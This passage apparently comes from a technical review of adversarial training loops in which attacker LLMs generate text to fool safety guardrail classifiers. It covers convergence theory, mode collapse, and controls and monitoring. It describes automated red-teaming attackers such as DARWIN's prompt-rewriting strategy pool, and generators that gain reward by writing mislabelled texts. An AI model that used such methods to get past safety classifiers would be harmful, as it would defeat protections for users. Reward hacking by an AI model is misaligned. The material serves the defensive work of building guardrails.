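The generator's output changes every round, and each retraining fixes the weakness it targets, but the classifier always has one serious weakness, however many rounds are run. This cycling can happen even if the generator writes only one kind of text at a time. Pooling the output of several rounds may therefore make cycling look like a cure for mode collapse.

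Keeping old examples in the training set makes this less likely. DuoGuard keeps them, but Apple's classifier continues training on new batches of generated text and could forget what it learned from earlier ones.

The generator's success rate alone can't show whether it is cycling through old strategies. In GPT-Red's training, the rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the generator found another, but the same pattern would appear if the generator were returning to an old one. A better test is to save both models at each stage of training and run every generator against every defender. If an early generator does well against a late defender, the defender has lost some of its earlier resistance.

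When Wallace and colleagues ran this comparison, later attackers did better against almost every version of the defender, and early attackers did poorly. The defenders' resistance to attacks outside the training set also rose fairly steadily. Both results are evidence against cycling, at least in that run. The guardrail teams don't report a comparison like this, so their results can't rule out cycling.

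### Measuring variety

Researchers most often measure variety by the average distance between embeddings, which depends on the length of the attacks as well as their strategy. In Tava's experiment, pairs of short attacks were further apart than pairs of long ones even before training, and attacks roughly doubled in length in two of the three runs. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final loss of variety was 28–32% instead of 37–39%. An early check would also have missed the later loss in two runs, because variety first rose to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting level.

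A repeated strategy can also be hard to detect when the seeds cover different subjects. In DuoGuard's data, variants of a medical seed will be far from variants of a legal seed even if the generator alters both seeds in the same way. Comparing variants of the same seed, as Tava did with attacks on the same request, avoids this problem.

Counting groups of similar texts gives a more intuitive number, but the result depends on how similar two texts must be to count as one group and on how many attacks succeed. In Kwon and colleagues' comparison, an older attacker called Jailbreak-R1 succeeded in only 7.4% of 1,024 attempts. Those roughly 75 successes formed about 75 groups, so nearly every one was different. Stable-GFlowNet had about 950 successes in 134 groups, so it found more weaknesses in total but repeated itself far more.

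Counting categories of harm shows whether a generator has missed whole subjects. Yun and colleagues adopted a category-based measure after finding that prompts whose embeddings were far apart often fell into only a few categories. However, a generator that applied one template to all 11 categories would get the highest possible score. The measure also relies on a classifier to assign the categories, and the classifier can put harmless text in a harmful category.

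Entropy can measure the variety of strategies instead of tokens if every text has a strategy label. A generator that uses four strategies equally often has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that uses the first 97% of the time and the others 1% each has only about 0.24, although a simple count would give four for both. Tava's program assigned the labels by matching each successful attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions, using the same embedding model that measured distance. An error in that model could affect both measures, and Tava had no human labels for comparison.

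## Is the loop guaranteed to converge?

The DuoGuard paper (Deng et al., AISTATS 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the generator and classifier approach a stable state in which neither would improve by changing on its own. The theorem describes an idealised version of the loop, and its conditions require a β so large that the generator would learn almost nothing.

### The game and its equilibrium

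The theorem treats training as a game with a single score:

score = average of −log p(intended label | text) − β × KL(generator‖reference model)

The average is taken over the texts the generator writes. The generator is trained to maximize the score and the classifier to minimize it. This is called a minimax game.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time.

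An equilibrium can exist without the players ever reaching it. If two rock-paper-scissors players always pick the move that beats the opponent's last one, they cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. Deng and colleagues therefore need to prove both that an equilibrium exists and that training approaches it.

### Why an equilibrium exists

The first proof uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem. In many games, the order in which the players choose matters because the second player can respond to the first. Von Neumann showed that the order doesn't affect the final score if blending two strategies never hurts the player who blends them and the available strategies meet some technical conditions.

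The DuoGuard game has this property. Suppose one classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their losses are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. A classifier that averages their probabilities gives the correct label 0.5 and has a loss of only 0.693. Blending two generators gives the average of their rewards, and the KL penalty on the blend is never more than the average of their penalties. Since the order of play doesn't matter, the two players' best strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

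### Why best responses approach it

The second proof assumes that, in every round, each model switches to its best response to the other. It shows that these responses form a contraction, a rule that brings any two points closer together. For example, the rule "halve the number and add 1" turns 10 into 6, then 4, 3 and 2.5, and approaches 2 from any starting number. The Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeating a contraction leads to the same point from any start.

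Deng and colleagues calculate how much the best generator can change when the classifier changes, and how much the best classifier can change when the generator does. Multiplying the two limits gives the condition for a contraction:

4 / (δ × β × γ^(1 + 1/β) × α) < 1

- γ (gamma) is the lowest probability that the classifier can give to either label on any text.
- α (alpha) is the lowest overall probability with which the generator writes any possible text.
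- δ (delta) is a lower limit on the constant that makes the ideal generator's probabilities add up to 1.

If the left side is 0.5, the distance from the equilibrium at least halves every two rounds, so 20 rounds reduce it to less than a thousandth of its starting value. Mathematicians call this linear convergence, although the distance shrinks exponentially.

### What the theorem assumes

Some of the assumptions are harmless. The number of possible texts must be finite, which is true if texts have a maximum length. The constant for δ can never be less than 1, so a suitable δ always exists. The proof also assumes that every seed text is equally likely, which a developer could arrange by removing duplicates.

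Assuming exact best responses is much less realistic, because it requires that each model can represent any probability distribution and finds the ideal one in every round. DuoGuard's brief DPO updates fall well short of this, and its classifier learns from filtered mistakes instead of everything the current generator writes.

The limit γ conflicts with the formula for the best classifier, which depends only on how often the generator writes a text under each label. If the generator always follows its instructions, a harmful text never appears under the label "safe", so the best classifier gives "safe" a probability of zero for that text, which is below γ. Capping the classifier's probabilities would repair the proof, but the published formula has no cap.

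The theorem assumes a minimum α, which rules out complete mode collapse in advance because α is zero for a generator that no longer produces some texts. A nearly collapsed generator could still meet the assumption with a tiny α, but β would then have to be even larger to satisfy the rate condition. The theorem therefore can't show that the loop prevents mode collapse.

### How large would beta have to be?

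Deng and colleagues write that the rate condition holds if β is large enough, but they don't calculate how large. Their own definitions give a minimum. Let N be the number of possible texts:

1. The probabilities of all N texts add up to 1, so the lowest one, α, can't exceed 1/N.
2. The constant for δ is an average of p(intended label | text)^(−1/β). No probability in it is below γ, so δ can't exceed γ^(−1/β), and δ × γ^(1/β) can't exceed 1.
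3. The two labels' probabilities add up to 1, so γ can't exceed 1/2.

With these limits, the left side of the condition is at least 8N/β, so it can be less than 1 only if β is greater than 8N.

DuoGuard's generator has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Even if every text were a single token, β would have to exceed 1,024,000 for convergence to be guaranteed. The experiments used 0.01, about 100 million times smaller. For two-token texts, β would have to exceed 130 billion, and real prompts often have dozens of tokens.

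These figures are favorable to the theorem because they assume a γ of exactly 1/2, which would force the classifier to give every text a 50% chance of being harmful. If the classifier could go as low as 1%, the minimum β would rise from 8N to 400N, or about 51 million for one-token texts.

With a β of a million, the reward would barely change the generator. Under the exponential formula for the ideal generator, the probability of a text that the classifier gets badly wrong (a probability of 0.01 for the correct label) would rise by only 0.0005% relative to that of a text it gets right (0.99). The equilibrium would be nearly the same as the reference model and a classifier trained on its output, which a developer could get without training the generator.

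Other games have the same trade-off. *The Harder Path* (2026) studies two-player games in which a KL penalty applies to both players. A heavier penalty speeds up convergence but also moves the equilibrium away from the original game's, by an amount that can grow in proportion to the penalty.

### A smaller beta can be enough

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The loop might still converge when β is too small to satisfy it, as a simple case shows.

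Suppose there are only two possible texts, A and B, and one seed for each label. The reference model writes A 60% of the time from the harmful seed and 40% of the time from the safe seed. In each round, the generator makes its best response to the classifier, and then the classifier makes its best response to the generator. The formulas in the DuoGuard paper give these probabilities that A is harmful:

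| | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Round 1 | 55% | 40% | 0% |
| Round 2 | 58% | 77% | 100% |
| Round 3 | 56% | 12% | 0% |
| Round 4 | 57% | 99% | 100% |

With a β of 2, the classifier settles at about 57%, although the theorem requires a β above 16 for two texts. With a β of 0.5, each response overshoots. The classifier first leans towards "harmful" for A, so the generator writes A more often from the safe seed. The classifier then leans towards "safe", and the generator switches back with a stronger preference than before.

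Each round multiplies the classifier's distance from equilibrium, measured in log odds, by −1/β, so the distance shrinks if β is above 1 and grows if β is below 1. A case with more texts but still one seed per label also needs a β above 1 to converge. At DuoGuard's β of 0.01, the distance would grow a hundredfold each round until the classifier could go no further, and its answers would swing from one extreme to the other.

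DuoGuard's loop may not behave this way. The swings come from exact best responses, whereas DuoGuard makes small, incomplete updates. These updates break the theorem's assumptions, but they may also keep the loop steadier.

A similar result exists for mean field games, which model a crowd of agents who each respond to the rest of the crowd. In *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cui and Koeppl (2021) prove convergence only when the weight on a KL penalty exceeds a threshold that grows roughly with the square of the number of possible actions, though they found that much smaller weights often worked in practice.

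### Convergence with smaller steps

Theorems about gradual updates need much weaker conditions. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) studies games in which a table gives the payoff for each pair of moves and both players earn a bonus for randomness. In its method, each player predicts the opponent's next strategy, then takes a small step in response. The players converge at a linear rate for any positive weight on the bonus, and the number of steps hardly depends on the number of possible moves.

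The number of steps does depend on the largest payoff divided by that weight. For a guardrail loop with a β of 0.01 and a maximum loss of 4.6 (the loss when the correct label gets a probability of 0.01), this ratio is 460. If the result carried over, the loop would need at least hundreds of small steps, but it wouldn't need an enormous β.

The convergence guarantee for payoff-table games that penalise both players doesn't carry over directly to DuoGuard, because the classifier's log loss doesn't fit into a payoff table and DuoGuard penalises only the generator. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves convergence for a game with a KL penalty, using step sizes that shrink over time, but it also penalises both players. These results suggest that a better theorem for guardrail loops may be possible, although it would still have to cover neural networks.

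### What happened to the same guarantee for GANs

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proved a similar theorem for GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the paper that introduced them. The generator learns to match the distribution of the real data exactly if both models are powerful enough and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. They acknowledged that this guarantee doesn't cover real networks, which can represent only some distributions.

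Later work found that GAN training can fail to converge even in a tiny example. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, analysed a GAN in which every real data point is the number 0. The generator always outputs a number θ, and the discriminator gives each number x a score of ψ × x, where a higher score means that x looks more fake. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0. In the simplest version, one training step with learning rate h is:

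new θ = θ − h × ψ

new ψ = ψ + h × θ

When θ reaches 0, the generator's output is perfect, but ψ is then at its largest and pushes θ past the target. With infinitely small steps, the two numbers circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. With finite steps, they spiral outwards if both models are updated at the same time. At a learning rate of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 64% in 100 steps. When the two models took turns instead, Mescheder and colleagues saw them settle into a stable cycle.

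*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) shows that a more recent GAN design has the same problem unless developers add a penalty. Mescheder and colleagues proved that some penalties on the discriminator's slope restore convergence, at least when training starts close to the equilibrium. *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems* (2020) found that a stronger penalty shrank the cycle in a simple GAN trained on small photographs, until at a critical strength the cycle became a single point.

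These results show that training may not reach an equilibrium even when only one exists. They don't establish that guardrail loops cycle, because a guardrail generator learns from rewards and has its own KL penalty.

With neural networks, an equilibrium may not exist. Von Neumann's theorem assumes that every blend of two strategies is available, but averaging the weights of two networks doesn't blend their outputs. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proved that some GANs with restricted generators have no equilibrium. In one example, the generator can't spread its outputs as widely as the real data.

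They also trained three standard types of GAN on two image collections, then froze each discriminator and kept training the generator. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have lowered its loss any further. In all six cases its loss fell quickly and its images got worse. These GANs had produced good images without reaching an equilibrium, so a guardrail loop might also produce a good classifier without converging. Deng and colleagues don't report a similar test with a frozen classifier.

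### Would an equilibrium mean an accurate classifier?

Deng and colleagues write that, at the equilibrium, the classifier does its best to detect all possible harmful inputs. But the score in the game is an average over the texts the generator writes, so texts it rarely writes have little effect on it.

Suppose one kind of attack makes up a millionth of the generator's output, and the classifier gives these texts a 1% chance of being harmful. The loss on each one is 4.6, but together they add only 0.0000046 to the average loss. The theorem's ideal classifier would still correct this mistake, because it can adjust its answer to each text separately. A real classifier learns from a sample, and a batch of 10,000 texts, the size Apple's team used, would probably contain no examples of the attack. Even 16 million texts would contain only about 16.

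An attacker might write such texts all the time, so even a loop that had fully converged could leave the classifier weak against them.

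## How can decay and collapse be prevented or caught early?

At the settings developers use, no theorem guarantees that a guardrail loop will stay stable. They can limit how far and how fast the generator changes, and watch for signs of trouble. The three guardrail teams used several such controls, but rarely ran the same loop without one to see what difference it made:

| Control | What it limits | Who used it | Tested in a guardrail loop? |
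|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, including the one built into DPO | Drift from a reference model | All three teams | No |
| Clipping | How much the generator gains from changing one text's probability | Apple | No |
| DPO instead of online reinforcement learning | The effect of extreme rewards | DuoGuard, CHILLGuard | No |
| Low learning rate | The size of each step | DuoGuard, Apple | No |
| Variable β | Overtraining on easy pairs | CHILLGuard | Yes, but only by its effect on the classifier |
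| Training the generator from its base model | Drift across rounds | CHILLGuard, which updates it only once | No |
| Retraining the classifier from scratch | Damage from earlier rounds | DuoGuard, CHILLGuard | No |
| Keeping old generated examples | Forgetting by the classifier | DuoGuard | No |

### Which model should the KL penalty refer to?

A KL penalty can measure the generator's distance from the base model or from the previous round's generator. In the earlier example with two sentences, measuring from the previous round's generator let one sentence's probability rise from 90% to 98.8% in the second round. If the penalty had always measured from the base model and the rewards had stayed the same, the ideal generator would have stayed at 90%.

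A fixed reference also has a drawback. Once the classifier can handle the texts that the base model readily writes, its remaining mistakes may be on texts that the base model rarely writes, and the penalty discourages those. A developer could combine a weak penalty for departing from the base model with a stronger one for departing from the last round's model. Each reference model takes up memory and has to score every text, but DuoGuard already keeps a copy of the base model to use as the judge.

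Apple's penalty probably does not account for all of the generator's drift, even in the first round of reward training. Ilin and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on hard examples, apparently without a KL penalty, at ten times the learning rate they used for reward training. If reward training started from that fine-tuned model, the penalty did not include how far fine-tuning had already moved the generator from the original Dolphin model.

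The best evidence for these penalties comes from other tasks. In the visual-reasoning experiments described earlier, a tiny β was enough to stop GRPO from collapsing. In the experiments with human preferences, resetting the reference worked better than weakening the penalty. Neither result shows which reference would suit a generator that can earn rewards by writing mislabelled text.

### CHILLGuard's variable beta

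CHILLGuard lowers β for batches of hard pairs, which lets the generator drift further from the reference model. Under the formula for the ideal generator, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies a text's relative probability by about 150 when β is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.05. Real training produces much smaller changes than these.

A pair can be hard because the preferred text is a subtle edge case, or because it is a strange or mislabelled text that the generator would rarely write. The formula treats both cases alike, so CHILLGuard may be getting harder examples by making training less stable. CHILLGuard leaves out the most extreme pairs when calculating the average gap that sets β, but the published formulas don't remove them from the training batch.

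Yu and colleagues compared the variable β with standard DPO and found that the variable β gave higher overall F1 scores, though results varied by category. For the smallest classifier, F1 on harms tied to specific services was 68.1 with the untrained generator, 53.9 with standard DPO and 80.2 with the variable β. But for both larger classifiers, the variable β scored two to three points below standard DPO on commercial violations. F1 doesn't measure how far each generator moved during training, so the comparison doesn't establish how the variable β affects stability.

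### Clipping, gradient limits and learning rates

Clipping may not be enough by itself, since PPO normally includes it and Apple's PPO runs still collapsed.

Apple's published formula also differs from standard PPO. Suppose a text has a positive normalised reward, but updates on other texts have cut its probability to 0.7 times the old value. With a clipping range of 0.2, standard PPO still pushes the probability back up. Apple's formula replaces 0.7 with the constant 0.8, so that text's reward no longer affects its probability. Only the KL penalty could then help the probability recover. The formula may be a simplified version of what the team ran.

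A gradient-norm limit scales down the whole update when the gradient is too large. If the limit is 1 and a batch produces a gradient with a norm of 50, the program divides the gradient by 50, which shrinks the step but keeps its direction. This takes little compute and directly targets the huge gradients that Ilin and colleagues blame for collapse, yet they don't mention using a limit. It wouldn't stop slow decay, because a thousand ordinary updates in the same direction can still change the generator a lot.

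The optimizer may limit the effect of a single gradient spike. Apple's team fine-tuned with Adam, which divides each weight's average recent gradient by a measure of that gradient's typical size. With Adam's default settings, one extreme gradient can move a weight by at most about 3.2 times the learning rate in that step. If the team also used Adam for reward training, a series of bad updates rather than a single one probably caused the collapse.

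A lower learning rate makes each of the generator's training steps smaller. At a tenth of the rate, the generator needs roughly ten times as many steps to change as much, which gives the developer more chances to catch a problem but also slows useful learning. If DuoGuard's generator needed ten times as much training to make the same progress, each round would take 160 hours instead of 16.

### Why DPO might be steadier

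DPO limits the effect of extreme rewards because the weight on each pair's gradient can never exceed β. A text that the classifier gets wildly wrong gets no more weight than one it gets slightly wrong, whereas under REINFORCE with raw rewards it would get more.

DPO can still damage a generator. If both texts in a pair become less likely, the lost probability goes to other texts that the program hasn't scored, some of which may be incoherent. The pairs also go out of date as the generator changes, because an earlier version wrote them. DuoGuard limits this by training on each round's pairs only once.

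Nobody has published a comparison of PPO and DPO in the same guardrail loop. Deng and colleagues don't report trying PPO, and Ilin and colleagues don't report trying DPO.

### Restarting the generator and keeping old examples

Restarting the generator from its base model each round prevents drift from accumulating, but it can't prevent a breakdown within a round, and the generator loses what it learned in earlier rounds. To keep that knowledge, the developer could save the preference pairs from every round and train each new copy on all of them. If every round produced the same number of pairs, training DuoGuard's generator would take 16, 32 and 48 hours in three successive rounds instead of 16 each time, and the whole run would take about 22% longer.

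The developer should run the current classifier on the old texts before reusing them. Otherwise, some pairs would train the generator to exploit weaknesses that retraining has already fixed. Active Attacks resets its attacker every round for a different reason, to stop it from repeating itself. Its strong results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the reset contributes.

Retraining the classifier from scratch protects the generator indirectly, since a damaged classifier gives it misleading rewards. Yu and colleagues do this to avoid overfitting from repeated training, and it takes fairly little compute when the classifier is small.

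Keeping old generated examples helps the classifier retain what it learned in earlier rounds, but it also preserves their wrong labels. Suppose each round adds 100,000 texts and 10% have the wrong label. After three rounds, the training data contains 30,000 wrong labels, and a classifier trained from scratch will learn from all of them. The developer needs to record which round each text came from, so that a bad batch is easy to remove.

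### Fence rewrites the instructions

A generator can't decay or collapse in Apple's sense if its weights never change. *Fence*, from JPMorgan Chase, describes a loop that changes only the generator's instructions:

1. The generator, an LLM, receives some harmless real queries and a description of what the guardrail should block, and writes texts that break the rules.
2. A second model sees one real text and one synthetic text, decides which is which, and explains its decision.
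3. The program summarises which features gave the synthetic texts away and which made them look real.
4. Another LLM, the optimizer, rewrites the generator's instructions to make the texts more realistic.
5. The loop stops after a set number of rounds or when the optimizer judges that further changes would bring little improvement.

Instructions can also drift. The researchers first tried rewriting the second model's instructions as well, which originally limited it to judging language and style. After the first rewrite, the instructions described real texts as safe and synthetic texts as harmful. Every real text in the data was harmless and every synthetic one broke the rules, so the model could tell them apart by harmfulness without learning anything about realism. The researchers therefore froze its instructions.

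They used the finished data to train guardrails based on Gemma 3 1B and tested them on real queries that people had labelled. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries:

| Training data | Prompt injection: macro F1 / accuracy | Off-topic queries: macro F1 / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Gemma) | 0.45 / 0.80 | 0.44 / 0.77 |
| One pass through the generator | 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.45 / 0.73 |
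| Full *Fence* loop | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.66 / 0.76 |

The loop clearly helped, but the tests are small. Its three-point gain in accuracy on prompt injection amounts to about 17 of 581 queries. On off-topic queries, a guardrail that labeled every query safe would score 0.77 for accuracy and 0.44 for macro F1, the same as the original Gemma. The full loop scored much higher on macro F1, at 0.66, but no higher on accuracy.

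This comparison shows that revising the instructions can improve the data. The researchers didn't train a generator for comparison, so the results don't show whether frozen weights work better than trained ones. The loop also doesn't reward texts that fool the guardrail, so it may miss the guardrail's particular weaknesses.

### DARWIN searches for mistakes

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searches for the guardrail's mistakes without fine-tuning an attacker model. Its attacker learns by updating a pool of strategies for rewriting prompts and a table of which strategy to try after another has failed. It adds new strategies to the pool if they work against a test model, and discards near-duplicates.

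The guardrail does train. It starts from Qwen3Guard, an existing guardrail model, and faces rewritten versions of both harmful and harmless prompts. For each prompt, the attacker makes a limited number of attempts and stops at the first one that the guardrail misclassifies. If every attempt fails, the program uses the last one. The guardrail's training loss is:

loss = cross-entropy on the rewritten prompt + λ × cross-entropy on the original prompt

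With λ set to 1, both versions count equally, which helps the guardrail retain its ability to handle ordinary prompts. Unlike DuoGuard's classifier, the guardrail continues training from its latest weights each round.

Qi and colleagues report that the finished guardrail caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts on nine benchmarks, the highest of the models they tested. It allowed almost all harmless prompts on six other datasets and did best on two tests of excessive blocking. Some of this ability may come from Qwen3Guard rather than the loop.

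The attacker also outperformed LSA and MAGIC, two systems that do fine-tune an attacker model. Its average success rate on HarmBench was 29.5% higher than LSA's and 22.0% higher than MAGIC's. Qi and colleagues argue that repeated fine-tuning can make an attacker forget strategies that used to work, whereas a pool preserves them. That is plausible, but the systems differ in many other ways, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from leaving the weights unchanged.

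Even with frozen weights, the attacker could keep choosing the same few strategies, or write a prompt that no longer has its original intent. Qi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the prompt keeps that intent. If the program doesn't also check that it does before training the guardrail, stopping at the first misclassified prompt would favour mislabelled prompts.

### ToxiGAN uses neutral text as an anchor

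*ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) still trains its generators, but uses harmless text to guide them. The paper uses "semantic drift" to mean that text that should be toxic gradually becomes neutral. This is closer to losing the intended label than to the incoherence that Ilin and colleagues call decay.

ToxiGAN uses a small neural network as the generator for each type of toxic text, and an ordinary LLM to write neutral texts on similar subjects. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the generator learns to make its texts less similar to the closest neutral text. If a generated text has cosine similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 with three neutral texts, the loss is 0.7. In the second, the generator learns to make a discriminator accept its texts as real examples of the right type. Without the second step, the generator could move away from neutral text by writing nonsense.

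The set of anchors shrinks during training. After each epoch, the program discards the real neutral examples that the discriminator scores as least typical, until about 100 remain to guide the LLM.

Li and colleagues used the generated texts to train two standard classifiers on four hate-speech datasets, averaging five runs. The table shows F1 on the hateful classes, averaged over the datasets:

| Generator | BERT | RoBERTa |
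|---|---|---|
| Without neutral texts | 44.3 | 47.0 |
| With neutral texts, but no step away from them | 45.7 | 47.8 |
| Full ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 48.4 |

Each addition helped by about half a point to a point and a half. The full version's loss was also smoother on the only dataset for which the researchers show training curves. They argue that alternating between the two losses works better than adding them, because the losses change at different rates, but they didn't test the summed loss in this ablation.

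Copying this method directly would be a mistake for a guardrail loop, because pushing harmful text away from neutral text makes it easier to recognise, and a guardrail needs harmful examples that look almost harmless. A developer could instead use a fixed set of safe and harmful edge cases, written by people, to check whether the generator still follows both instructions.

### What to record each round

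No single measurement reveals every failure:

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original base model | Slow drift that may lead to decay | Wrong labels and nonsense that the base model considers likely |
| Gradient norm | Sudden large updates | Slow decay through ordinary updates |
| Spread of rewards | Near ties and extreme values | Whether a high reward comes from an edge case or a wrong label |
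| Entropy | Output that is becoming too predictable or too random | One strategy in many different wordings |
| Repetition | Loops and near-copies | Random words, or one strategy applied to many subjects |
| Label agreement | Reward hacking | Mistakes that the generator and the judge share |
| Classifier's score on fixed human-written data | Damage to the classifier | New kinds of attack, and broken text that the classifier hasn't trained on yet |

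To estimate the KL divergence, the program scores each generated text with both the generator and the base model, then averages the difference in log probability. If the generator gives a 50-token text a log probability of −60 and the base model gives it −75, the difference is 15, or 0.3 per token. The per-token figure is easier to compare between rounds because the total tends to grow with the length of the text. A generator has to change to learn, so a rising KL divergence isn't always bad, but it is a reason to look at the other measurements.

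The developer should run these checks with the same instructions and temperature every round, and record results for safe and harmful texts separately. If the two are averaged together, the developer could miss a generator that writes harmful texts well but answers the instruction to write safe ones with asterisks. They would notice this immediately by reading a few dozen outputs.

Checks during a round matter too, because in the search-agent experiments described earlier, the decline began well before the gradients exploded.

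The human-written data should be split into a validation set for deciding when to stop and a test set for measuring the final classifier. *Fence* tests its guardrails on real queries, but its validation data contains synthetic text, so its choice of checkpoint could favour a model that has learned the generator's style. The validation set also has to be large enough to detect small drops in performance. If a classifier catches 80% of 400 harmful prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so a one-point drop may be noise.

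### When to stop, and what to keep

Suppose a developer runs four rounds without a label filter, starting from a classifier with an AUPR of 0.74 on the validation set. Each round, the generator writes new texts, people check the labels of 400 of them, and the classifier retrains:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, all texts | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 1.38 |
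| Average reward, correctly labelled texts | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Share of labels that are correct | 96% | 94% | 83% | 61% |
| KL divergence from the base model | 5 | 9 | 20 | 45 |
| AUPR after retraining | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

In this example, the average reward rises every round, but after round 2 the whole increase comes from the growing number of mislabelled texts, which earn an average reward of 3.0. The correctly labelled texts are no harder for the classifier than before, so the rising average doesn't show that the generator is improving.

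The developer could decide in advance to stop the run if fewer than 90% of the sampled labels are correct or if AUPR stays below its best value for two rounds in a row. The label rule stops the run in round 3, before the classifier trains on the bad texts. The AUPR rule alone wouldn't stop it until the end of round 4, because it requires a second low round in case the small drop in round 3 is noise. With rounds as long as DuoGuard's, checking the labels would save about 100 hours.

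Under either rule, the developer should keep the classifier from round 2. They should also keep the generator that wrote round 2's texts, rather than the version saved at the end of that round, which wrote the bad texts in round 3. Resuming training from there with the same settings would probably cause the same problem, so the developer should first add a label filter or tighten the KL penalty.

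The developer also has to choose in advance which score to use for picking the best checkpoint. In Apple's ToxicChat results, the classifier trained on text from the fine-tuned generator had the higher AUPR, but the one trained without the generator's text had the higher F1. Choosing a new threshold on the validation set each round would make the F1 scores easier to compare.
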